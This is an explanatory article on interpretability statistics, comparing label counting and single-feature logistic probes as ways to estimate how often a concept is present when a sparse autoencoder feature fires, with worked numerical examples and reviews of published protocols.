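# Estimating how strongly a feature predicts a concept: counting labels versus fitting linear probes

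## The quantity being estimated: the probability of a concept when a feature is active

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes internally. A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers search these numbers for signals, or features, that occur together with a concept a person would recognise, such as Arabic script or a harmful request. A common measure of how strongly a feature predicts a concept is a conditional probability, the probability that the concept is present given that the feature is active. Researchers estimate it either by counting labelled examples or by fitting a small statistical model, called a probe, to the strength of the feature. The two methods sometimes agree exactly, but not always, and each has different weaknesses when there are few examples,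 when the concept is rare, or when the feature was selected from thousands of candidates.

### Features, thresholds and labels

A feature here is any single number computed from a network's activations, such as the output of one neuron. Many neurons are hard to describe with a single label because they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

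Their answer was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. In symbols,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where x is the activation vector, b a constant, dᵢ the fixed direction that belongs to feature i, and fᵢ(x) the strength of that feature on this input. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps down the number of active features, so on any one token most of the fᵢ are zero. Bricken and colleagues drew 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million on the activations of GPT-4. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to find. Its features come without names, and a person or a program has to work out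 afterwards what each one responds to.

Counting requires classing each feature value as active or inactive, so the researcher sets a threshold and calls the feature active, or firing, when its value is above that threshold. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses zero, a common choice for SAE features. Some autoencoders have a built-in threshold. In the JumpReLU design, described in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026), the encoder sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Researchers can also count a feature as active on a fixed share of the inputs, such as the 5% where its value is highest. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) does this for neurons.

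The choice can change the answer a lot. One feature that Bricken and colleagues study responds to Arabic script. Of all the tokens on which it is active, 81% are in Arabic script, but the share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its value exceeds 5.

A concept label is a yes-or-no mark on a token, a passage or an image patch. People labelled the images that Klotz and colleagues use. When raters disagree, Oikarinen and colleagues count the concept as present if at least half of the raters saw it. Bricken and colleagues needed no raters for Arabic script, because its characters have their own Unicode blocks. A language model can label concepts that can't be identified by a rule like this. Errors in labels from any of these sources carry over into the probability.

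P(c|f) is the probability that concept c is present given that feature f is active. A high value gives a researcher grounds for naming the feature after the concept. It is also evidence that the feature stands for one thing. Bricken and colleagues took particular care over this measure, because a feature that fires only in one rare context cannot be a mixture like the neuron above. For a monitor that raises an alarm when the feature is active, P(c|f) is the probability that the alarm is right. Mallagundla and Patel cite Rakuten, where probes on SAE features detected personal data in production, but add that researchers still dispute whether SAE features work better than raw activations for such purposes. Steering pushes a model's output towards a concept by turning a feature up. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) observe in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that people usually choose the feature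 by looking at the texts that activate it.

### A worked example

Take 100,000 tokens, 1,000 of which carry the concept, and a feature that is active on 800 tokens, 600 of them with the concept.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Feature inactive | 400 | 98,800 | 99,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The top row gives P(c|f) = 600/800 = 0.75, so the concept is present on three-quarters of the tokens where the feature fires.

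Coverage, P(f|c), is the probability that the feature is active given that the concept is present. From the left-hand column, it is 600/1,000 = 0.60, so the feature misses 400 of the 1,000 tokens where the concept is present.

Neither figure means much without the base rate, the share of all tokens that carry the concept, which is 1,000/100,000 = 0.01 here. This is the probability we would give the concept before looking at the feature. Dividing P(c|f) by the base rate gives the lift, 0.75/0.01 = 75, so the concept is 75 times as likely when the feature is active as it is across all tokens. Lift cannot exceed one divided by the base rate, which is 100 in this example. The Arabic-script feature has a lift of about 620, because Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the active ones. This lift is higher largely because the script is rare, so lifts for concepts with different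 base rates are not directly comparable.

Bayes' theorem ties these quantities together. With P(f) = 800/100,000 = 0.008 for the share of tokens on which the feature is active,

P(c|f) = P(f|c) × P(c) / P(f) = 0.60 × 0.01 / 0.008 = 0.75.

Two other scores measure how much the set of active tokens and the set of concept tokens overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either, which gives 600/(600 + 200 + 400) = 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of P(c|f) and coverage, or 2 × 600/(800 + 1,000) = 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank features in the same order and only one needs to be reported. Neither score depends on the 98,800 tokens where the feature is inactive and the concept is absent.

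Changing the label shows why one number is not enough. Suppose we replace the concept with a much broader one that applies to 20,000 tokens, including all 800 on which the feature is active. P(c|f) rises to 1.00, but coverage drops to 0.04, lift to 5 and F1 to 0.08. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same point with a neuron that responds to pets, for which "animal" scores as well on P(c|f) as "pet". A label that is too narrow produces the opposite pattern. If it applies to only 100 tokens and the feature is active on all of them, coverage is 1.00 but P(c|f) is 0.125.

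### Precision, recall and other names

The literature has no settled name for P(c|f). The two most common names, precision and recall, refer to different measures of a classifier. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that are predicted to be positive. P(c|f) is precision if the feature is treated as a prediction of the concept, and recall if the concept is treated as a prediction of the feature.

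Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, treat the feature as a detector for the concept. The feature makes 800 positive predictions, 600 of them correct, so P(c|f) is precision and coverage is recall. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a game-playing agent, uses the same convention. Oikarinen and colleagues instead say a label's purpose is to predict the feature's activity, a framing they call simulation. The 800 active tokens are then the ground truth, and the label correctly predicts 600 of them, so P(c|f) is recall and coverage is precision. They acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary and has led to conflicting definitions.

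Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", with an explanation that matches every instance of "stop". They say such explanations have good recall and poor precision, because the explanation covers every activation but also many cases where the feature is inactive. If the feature is treated as the detector instead, it has good precision and poor recall, so a reader who misses the switch will mistake a result for its opposite.

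Bricken and colleagues use a third pair of words, specificity and sensitivity. "Specificity" can also mislead, because in medical statistics it means the share of negative cases that test negative. In the worked example, that share is 98,800/99,000, or 0.998, which is much higher than 0.75.

| Source | What acts as the predictor | Name for 600/800 | Name for 600/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Feature | Precision | Recall |
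| *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* | Feature | Precision | Recall |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Concept label | Recall | Precision |
| Gao and colleagues | Explanation | Recall | Precision |
| Bricken and colleagues | Feature | Specificity | Sensitivity |

F1 and IoU stay the same under either framing. For the other two quantities, the terms from here on are P(c|f) and coverage.

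### Two ways to estimate it

The counting estimate comes from labeling examples on which the feature is active and calculating the fraction that carry the concept. It needs labels only for these active examples, 800 here instead of 100,000. Estimating coverage, the fraction of the concept's examples on which the feature is active, takes more work because it also requires finding the concept where the feature is inactive.

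Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, turns an input z into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e^−(wz + b)), which traces an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The weight w sets how steeply the probability changes with z, and the intercept b shifts the curve along the z-axis. Fitting the model means choosing the w and b that make the observed labels most probable.

A single-feature probe is a logistic regression whose input z is the value of one feature. It gives a probability for each activation strength, whereas counting gives one probability for all active tokens. The probe can therefore show that a weak activation of the Arabic-script feature is much weaker evidence of Arabic script than a strong one. Gao and colleagues fitted such probes to every feature of an autoencoder on 61 labelled tasks and kept the best feature for each task.

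### What a high value leaves open

P(c|f) depends on the dataset as well as the feature, so a reported value should name its corpus. In the worked example, the feature fires on 60% of concept tokens and about 0.2% of the rest. If it kept both rates in a corpus where 10% of tokens carried the concept, P(c|f) would rise from 0.75 to 0.97 with no change in the network. The two firing rates can also shift between datasets. In the game studied in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, the features cover some shapes better than others, even though the shapes play symmetric roles. One possible reason is that the agent prefers to clear one shape before another, and this affects which positions appear in the data.

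A feature with a high value can still miss many examples of the concept. The Arabic-script feature fails to fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic-script feature fires instead. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps systematically. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. This approximates the share of a concept's examples that activate the feature, using similarity to the known examples in place of a concept label. Among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poorly written texts do not seem to explain these failures: human judges rated 79% of the new texts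 that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, against 83% for real examples under the same test. However, the researchers had first excluded most of their sample, including rare features and those that did not fire reliably on shortened text, so the 6% does not describe the full sample.

One known cause of low coverage is feature absorption, in which a general feature (such as mathematics) doesn't fire where a more specific one (such as algebra) does. Pooling several features and counting the group as active when any member is active can recover coverage, but it sometimes lowers P(c|f). For example, suppose two features fire on the same 600 concept tokens, and each also fires on 200 non-concept tokens that the other doesn't. P(c|f) is then 0.75 for each feature alone and 0.60 for the pair.

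A feature may also respond to something that accompanies the concept rather than to the concept itself. Klotz and colleagues tested for this with pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird's belly changed from solid to striped. They checked whether the features matched to that attribute switched on or off with the change. Features from larger autoencoders matched the labels better statistically but tended to respond less reliably to the change. Probes have the same problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A probe that appears to detect grammar may be detecting frequency instead.

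Even a feature that tracks a concept may play no part in what the model does with that concept. P(c|f) measures only the association between the two, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states that a causal claim requires intervening on the feature and measuring the change in the model. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic-script feature to zero, ran the rest of the network, and found that the model predicted Arabic text less well, so this feature was both associated with Arabic script and used by the model.

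What a feature predicts often differs from what it causes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe that reads truth or falsehood from the whole activation vector of the model Gemma-2-9B. They ranked SAE features by alignment with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54, while removing features from the probe's list alone flipped 6% and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The study covers one model and one task, and alignment with a probe is a different measure from P(c|f), but both are based on what a feature is associated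 with.

Arad and colleagues found a similar split when steering Gemma 2 models. A feature that fires strongly on the word "primary" had no useful effect when they turned it up, and at high strength the model simply repeated "school". Another feature made the model write fluently about hair, although the tokens that activated it most were not words for hair. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as successful. Monitoring doesn't require this test, because the association only has to hold on the text being monitored. For steering, P(c|f) can at most suggest candidate features.

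## Counting labels where the feature fires

The figure of 600/800 = 0.75 in the worked example is the result of a procedure with seven steps.

1. Run the model on a corpus, and pass its activations through the autoencoder if the feature comes from an SAE.
2. Record the feature's value at every token.
3. Set a threshold and mark each token as active or inactive.
4. Choose the unit to count: a token, a span of fixed length, a passage or a whole document. A unit longer than a token usually counts as active if the feature fires on at least one token in it.
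5. Align the concept labels with the units, so that each unit has a yes or a no.
6. Count the active units, n, and the active units that carry the label, k. This k is the co-occurrence count.
7. Divide. The estimate of P(c|f) is k/n.

The division is simple. Apart from chance error, which a confidence interval measures, most possible errors come from the threshold, the unit, the alignment and the labels.

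### Where to set the threshold

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) uses both common thresholds, zero and a top percentile, and computes the percentile separately for each neuron.

The two rules can give very different results on a sparse feature. The feature in the worked example is active on 0.8% of tokens, so 4,200 of the 5,000 tokens in the top 5% would have a feature value of zero. Only about 17 of those 4,200 would carry the concept, so P(c|f) would be 617/5,000, or 0.12.

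The zero rule fails in the opposite case, when a neuron is positive on half of all tokens. Such a neuron fires on 50,000 tokens, but the corpus has only 1,000 concept tokens, so P(c|f) cannot exceed 0.02, even if the neuron's strongest values pick out the concept perfectly. *SAE-Audit* (2026) had this problem when it compared SAE features with neurons and random directions. On passages that a language model had written for a different feature's name, SAE features scored 2–4%, while neurons and random directions scored 36–66% because they are active on almost any text.

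Within the active tokens, a higher threshold usually raises P(c|f) and lowers coverage. Suppose the 800 active tokens, sorted by strength and cut into quarters, look like this:

| Quarter of the active tokens | With the concept | P(c\|f) within the quarter | P(c\|f) for this quarter and all stronger ones | Coverage for the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
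| Next 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Next 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Strongest 200 | 190 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Raising the threshold past the weakest quarter removes tokens that carry the concept less often than average, so the share of the remaining tokens that carry it goes up. Coverage cannot rise, because its denominator is always the same 1,000 concept tokens. A researcher who uses only the strongest quarter can accurately report 0.95 for a feature that misses four-fifths of the concept tokens.

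However, P(c|f) does not always rise with the threshold. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) plotted neuron activations separately for different concepts and found roughly bell-shaped, partly overlapping distributions centred on different values. If a concept sits in the middle of a neuron's range, a high threshold excludes it, so the count needs an upper limit on activation as well as a lower one.

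A raw threshold does not carry over from one model to another. To select features active enough to study, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) required a maximum activation above 0.1 in one model and above 100 in another, because the two models' activations differ that much in scale. One remedy is to express the threshold as a fraction of the feature's maximum, as *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) did for models trained on board games. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) does the same, with thresholds of 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1. In *InterPLM*, a study of protein language models, Simon and Zou (2024) rescaled each feature to a maximum of 1, tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and kept whichever gave the highest F1 for each pair of feature and concept. They then measured the chosen pairs on separate proteins, which matters because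 the best of five thresholds will tend to score slightly too high on the data used to select it. The maximum is a single observation, so one unusually strong activation in a larger corpus changes every threshold defined as a fraction of it.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses one threshold for a whole autoencoder, the median of all positive activations pooled across features. This makes features comparable, but a feature whose activations are all low may rarely count as active.

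A BatchTopK autoencoder keeps only the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so whether a feature's activation on one token is above zero depends on the other tokens in the batch. The same text can therefore give different counts on different runs. *MetaSAEs* (2026) solves this by giving each feature a fixed threshold, chosen on 5 million tokens so that the feature fires about as often as it did under the batch rule.

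Any threshold also discards the difference between weak and strong activations. Using neurons whose function they already knew, Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well various scores rank correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, P(c|f) averaged 0.67 and F1 0.81, while correlation, which uses the full activation values, reached 0.88. The researchers suggest that binarising loses information and that no single threshold suits every neuron. Reports of P(c|f) should therefore state the threshold used, and preferably also give P(c|f) at several others.

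### Tokens, spans and documents

Counting by token suits a concept that applies to a single token, such as its script, but some labels apply to longer stretches of text. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, study a model that sorts news articles by topic, so each label applies to a whole article. They count an article as active if the feature fires on at least one of its tokens. One of their rankings orders features by the share of active articles whose true topic is, say, world news, which is P(c|f) with the article as the unit.

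The trouble with longer units is that almost anything turns up in them. If each token carries the label with probability p, independently of the others, it lacks the label with probability 1 − p. A span of w tokens lacks it throughout with probability (1 − p)^w. The share of spans that contain the label at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^w.

For a label on 1% of tokens and a window of 32 tokens, this gives 1 − 0.99³² = 0.275, so more than a quarter of the windows contain the label. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, train autoencoders on spans of 32 to 512 tokens. For the same label, the formula gives 72% at 128 tokens and 99.4% at 512.

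A feature that fires at random would thus have a P(c|f) of 0.275 in 32-token windows. Dividing that by the token base rate of 0.01 would give a lift of 27.5, even though the feature has no relation to the concept. Dividing by the base rate for 32-token windows, which is also 0.275, gives the correct lift of 1. If the windows are centred on firing tokens, the comparison windows should be the same length and centred on randomly chosen tokens.

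Real labels are rarely independent. Arabic characters come in sentences, and mentions of a disease tend to cluster. Suppose the 1,000 concept tokens in the worked example come in 50 runs of 20. The 100,000 tokens make 3,125 windows of 32, and a run of 20 overlaps 1.6 windows on average. The concept then appears in about 80 windows, or 2.6%, while the formula predicts 859. The true share could be anywhere from 1%, if the concept tokens fill whole windows, to 32%, if no two share a window. The formula is useful as a warning about inflation, but the base rate itself should be measured by counting the windows that contain the concept.

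Features cluster as well. Wang and colleagues measured how much more often a feature fires in both of two neighbouring spans of a document than in both of two spans drawn at random from different documents. The same comparison would show how much a label clusters. Because of clustering, 800 active tokens provide less evidence than 800 independent tokens would.

Differences in document length can also make a feature seem to predict an unrelated label. Suppose half the texts in a corpus have 32 tokens and half have 512, and each token independently has a 1% chance of carrying the label and a 0.8% chance of activating the feature. Nearly all the long texts contain both, and most of the short ones contain neither. The label is therefore present in 63% of all texts but in 86% of those where the feature fires. This difference comes entirely from length, so researchers should cut texts to a common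 size or compare only texts of similar length.

When the feature and the label differ in size, the same unit may not suit both P(c|f) and coverage. Simon and Zou describe a feature that fires on two particular positions in a type of protein domain hundreds of amino acids long. Every activation fell inside such a domain, so P(c|f) was perfect, but coverage counted by amino acid was only 0.011. They kept the amino acid as the unit for P(c|f) and counted coverage by domain, which raised it to 1.0. Coverage by amino acid measures how much of the domain the feature marks, while coverage by domain measures how many domains it finds.

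A labeller also sees only a limited window of text. Kerrigan and colleagues' test users complained that short snippets didn't always show enough context to tell what a feature stood for. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the firing token with up to 32 tokens before it. Leaving out the later text makes sense for a model that reads from left to right, since nothing after a token can affect the feature's value there.

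The layout of a window can also reveal whether the feature fired in it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored examples on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Each activating example was a 17-token window with the strongest activation on the ninth token, the centre, while the inactive examples almost never had a marked centre token. A rule that only checked whether the centre token was marked scored higher than the language models given the explanations.

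### Labels that start early or late

Even with tokens as the unit, a feature may not fire on exactly the tokens that carry its label. A tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and Bricken and colleagues found that their Arabic-script feature typically fires only on the second, while another feature fires on the first. Their feature for DNA sequences sometimes doesn't fire on the first few tokens of a sequence. It can also fire too early, on the prefix 5'- that comes before a sequence but is not itself DNA.

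The effect of a shift depends on the length of the labelled run. If every run has 20 tokens and the feature fires for 20 tokens but starts one token late, 19 of its 20 activations fall on labelled tokens, and both P(c|f) and coverage are 0.95. If the concept occupies a single token, the same delay makes both zero, even though the feature always follows the concept. A late start alone lowers only coverage, while firing before the run begins or after it ends lowers P(c|f).

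Labels made for words have to be mapped onto a model's smaller tokens. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) match each word to every token that overlaps it and take the feature values from the leftmost token. They argue that the word's identity first becomes available to the model at this token, and that averaging over the tokens might dilute the signal. But this rule would record the Arabic-script feature as inactive on Arabic characters that are split into several tokens, because the feature fires on the last token.

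A simple check is to shift the labels by one or two tokens in each direction and count again. A sharp peak at one shift suggests misalignment. Another option is to accept a label anywhere within two tokens of the activation, but the base rate then has to use the same five-token window.

### How the answer changes with activation strength

Counting labels separately within each range of activation strength gives a curve instead of a single P(c|f). Two early studies by Anthropic are the usual references for this method.

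Bricken and colleagues (2023) scored each token by log(P(s|Arabic script)/P(s)), which compares how likely a string s is in Arabic script with how likely it is in the whole corpus. They then split the feature's activations by this score, which produced the rise from 25% among the weakest activations to 98% among those above 5. When they weighted each activation by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic script. This weighting is justified in their single-layer model because a feature's effect on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activation.

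*Towards Monosemanticity* also examined features and neurons that were not hand-picked, dividing each one's activations into 11 equal-width intervals from zero to the maximum. One author scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the proposed interpretations better. The pattern therefore extends beyond the Arabic-script example, but the evidence comes from one annotator and a very small model.

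In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and to concepts that no character rule can identify, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations for each of four features. A grade of 0 meant the feature's description was irrelevant to the text, 1 that it was only vaguely related or applied elsewhere in the text, 2 that it was loosely related to the highlighted words, and 3 that it cleanly identified them. Strong activations were all highly consistent with the descriptions, and grades fell as activations weakened. The bridge feature responded weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

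Computing P(c|f) from these grades requires a cut-off. If 600 of 1,000 activations received a 3 and another 150 received a 2, P(c|f) would be 0.75 if a 2 counts as the concept and 0.60 if it doesn't. The researchers also chose the four features for their straightforward interpretations. The grader is now an old model, although the researchers checked some of its grades by hand.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, or the feature may respond more strongly to central examples than to related ones. The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, or the description may be slightly wrong. A strength curve cannot distinguish between these explanations. Templeton and colleagues also found that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity at the weak end without making the autoencoder's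 reconstruction much worse.

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) took that idea further by training autoencoders whose features can only be 0 or 1. Interpretability improved, but reconstruction got worse and more features fired constantly without a clear meaning. Once the scores were adjusted for how often features fire, ordinary autoencoders did slightly better. Weak activations make labelling harder, but removing them by design has not brought a net improvement so far.

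Later studies mostly still sample across activation strengths but omit the detailed curve. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that explanations scored better when the explaining model was given examples from the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each of four strength groups. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests descriptions on up to 50 activating examples spread over four groups, 50 random inactive examples, and a harder set of inactive examples on which a similar feature fires. *SAE-Audit* runs its test once on the strongest passages and once on passages spread evenly from weak to strong.

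*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reuses Anthropic's four grades on a Llama 3.1 feature labelled as mentions of coffee. It reverses the procedure by starting from sentences written to fit each grade and testing whether the feature activates, which is closer to measuring coverage.

The curve distinguishes features that have the same average. The feature in the table above has a P(c|f) of 0.75 overall, but 0.40 in its weakest quarter and 0.95 in its strongest. Another feature might have 0.75 in every quarter. A monitor could use the first feature more precisely by raising the threshold, with a known loss of coverage, but no threshold would improve the second. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would think the first feature almost perfect. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports a similar contrast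 for neurons in image models. Earlier work by Mu and Andreas had found that 31% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts at their highest activations. Over the full range the figure was about 85%, though this included every neuron whose labels were not all related across its ranges.

If tokens are sampled evenly across activation strengths, the rate in each range has to be weighted by the number of active tokens there to give the overall P(c|f), because weak activations are usually more common. Suppose three ranges of equal width hold 500, 200 and 100 of the 800 active tokens, with 318, 186 and 96 concept tokens. The rates are 0.64, 0.93 and 0.96. Their weighted average is 0.75, which matches the overall rate, while their plain average is 0.84. Groups with equal numbers of tokens don't need weighting, but they can put a wide range of strong activations in one group.

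### Errors in the labels

Counting treats the labels as correct, so labelling errors change the result. Suppose the labelling in the worked example misses 20% of the concept tokens at random. Of the 600 active tokens that carry the concept, only 480 have the label, so the estimate of P(c|f) drops from 0.75 to 480/800 = 0.60, even though the network and the feature are unchanged.

This error doesn't change coverage. The corpus now has 800 labelled tokens instead of 1,000, and the feature is active on 480 of them, so coverage is still 0.60. The lift stays at 75 because precision and the base rate both fall by a fifth. A researcher who compares two features on the same concept will still rank them correctly, but one who uses the feature as an alarm will underestimate its accuracy if they take the measured precision of 0.60 at face value.

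If the share of missed labels is known, the correction is easy: 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. More generally, suppose the labelling catches a share s of true cases and wrongly marks a share e of the others. Then

observed P(c|f) = s × true P(c|f) + e × (1 − true P(c|f)),

which can be solved for the true value, provided s and e are the same on active tokens as elsewhere. Often they are not. If all 200 missing labels fell on active tokens, the count would be 400/800, or 0.50. If they all fell on inactive tokens, it would remain 0.75.

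Labelling too many tokens as the concept distorts the estimates differently. If the labelling wrongly marks a random 1% of the 99,000 tokens without the concept, it adds 990 labels, but only 2 of them fall on active tokens. P(c|f) stays at 0.75, while coverage drops to 0.30 and the lift to 38. If 100 of the extra labels instead fall on the 200 active tokens without the concept, P(c|f) rises to 0.875.

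Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether P(c|f) detects missing and surplus labels, using neurons and probes from vision and language models. P(c|f) fell noticeably for 98.7% of these neurons and probes when half of the labels were deleted at random, but it fell for none when the number of labels was doubled at random.

Both problems appear in Anthropic's 2023 study. The rule for DNA accepted only strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it missed DNA written with spaces between triplets. Bricken and colleagues inspected examples where the feature and the rule disagreed, and the feature was indicating DNA in all but two. The rule for base64, a way of writing data as text, was too broad because it also accepted hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. The researchers think this explains most of why the correlation between the base64 feature and the rule was only 0.38.

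Simon and Zou found missing labels in Swiss-Prot, a professional database. One of their features marks a position in a protein pattern called the Nudix box, and all but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had that annotation. The remaining protein looked like a false positive, but they found a Nudix motif listed for it in a second database, InterPro.

Re-examining only the apparent false positives can raise the estimate of P(c|f) but never lower it, because wrong labels among the 600 apparent successes go unnoticed. In a fairer check, someone relabels a random sample of all active tokens, both labelled and unlabelled, without seeing the first label or the feature's value.

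## Fitting a logistic probe to a single feature

A single-feature probe can take the activation strength itself as its input, so unlike counting it needs no threshold.

### The model and the fitting procedure

The input is a list of N examples, each with a feature value z and a label y, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The logistic model introduced earlier can be written as

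P(c|z) = σ(wz + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

The log odds of the concept, ln(P/(1 − P)), are a linear function of z. The intercept b is the log odds at z = 0, and each increase of 1 in z adds w to the log odds. Fitting the probe gives values for b and w, which can then be used to calculate a probability for any new value of z.

To find them, a solver minimises the cross-entropy loss,

L(w, b) = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

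where p is the model's probability for that example. Each example costs minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to its actual label. A concept token costs 0.29 if the model gave it a probability of 0.75, and 4.61 if the model gave it 0.01, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Newton's method lowers the loss in steps, using its slope and its curvature. The slopes are

∂L/∂w = (1/N) Σ z(p − y) and ∂L/∂b = (1/N) Σ (p − y).

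The curvature is a 2×2 matrix H. Its diagonal entries are the averages of p(1 − p)z² and p(1 − p), and both off-diagonal entries are the average of p(1 − p)z. With g for the pair of slopes, one update is

(w, b) ← (w, b) − H⁻¹g.

The solver repeats this until the slopes are close to zero. The loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

In the worked example, let z be 1 on the 800 active tokens and 0 on the other 99,200. Starting from w = b = 0, every token has a probability of 0.5. After one update, the probability is 0.73 on active tokens and 0.12 on inactive ones. After two, these are 0.75 and 0.04. The probability on inactive tokens takes longer to converge because their rate is far from 0.5, but it reaches 0.0040, which is 400/99,200, by the seventh update.

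A probe with thousands of inputs would have a very large H. According to *Linear Models*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, the memory needed by the library's exact Newton solver grows with the square of the number of inputs. A single-feature probe has only two parameters, so it is practical to fit one to every feature in an autoencoder.

### Two published protocols

Gao and colleagues introduced this method for SAE features and called it a "1d probe". They credit similar earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who probed neurons, sometimes several at a time. They reasoned that a good autoencoder should contain features for concepts researchers already expect to find, such as sentiment or the language of a text. Their 61 tasks included classifying product reviews, identifying the occupations of people in Wikidata, and telling base64 from ordinary training text.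 They fitted the probes by Newton's method and recorded the lowest loss for each task. Fitting one probe per feature and task means nearly a billion fits for their autoencoder with 16 million features.

Each probe's input was the pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before the rule that sets most features to zero. The pre-activation has a value on every token and can be negative, so the probe can use differences between tokens on which the feature counts as inactive. The probe has no built-in cutoff between active and inactive tokens.

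The best loss on GPT-4 autoencoders improved during training, although they were not trained on the labels. It was also lower than the 0.600 baseline from probing individual coordinates of GPT-4's activation vector. Gao and colleagues value the metric because it takes little compute, but say it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. If a network represents "journalist" through several narrower features, a probe on any single one will do poorly even if the autoencoder has separated them well. They also call the metric "quite noisy" and think more and better tasks would help.

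*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) adapted the protocol to an autoencoder that gives several image and text models one shared set of 8,192 features. The labels came from Open Images, a collection of annotated photographs. Of its 601 labels, the 432 with at least 50 positive images in the test set each became a task.

1. Draw as many negative images as there are positive ones.
2. Convert each feature value to 1 if it is above zero and to 0 otherwise.
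3. Split the images into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.
4. Keep the 20 features that fire on the most positive training images.
5. Fit a logistic regression to each of the 20, with a penalty on large weights.
6. Choose the feature with the lowest validation loss and report its loss on the test images.

The conversion in step 2 appears only in the appendix, but the main text describes the input as the sparse value itself. The difference matters because a probe has a much simpler relation to counting when its input is on/off.

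Step 4 also uses counts, ranking features by how many positive images they fire on. The number of positive images is the same for all features in a task, so this ranks them by coverage. A feature that fires on only a few images, all of them positive, could have a perfect P(c|f) and still be dropped before anyone fits a probe to it.

The loss formula in both papers is missing a minus sign. Minimising it as written would minimise the log-likelihood, which would favour probes that assign high probability to the wrong labels.

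### Why a probe's loss is not P(c|f)

Both protocols report a loss, which combines P(c|f), coverage and the base rate in one number. On balanced data, always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. SPARC averaged about 0.54 on each of its two image models. A feature that fires on 38% of the positive images and none of the negative ones would give this loss, and so would a feature that fires on 77% of the positives and 23% of the negatives. In the balanced sample, P(c|f) is 1.00 for the first feature and 0.77 for the second, so a researcher cannot tell from the loss alone which feature more reliably indicates the concept when it fires.

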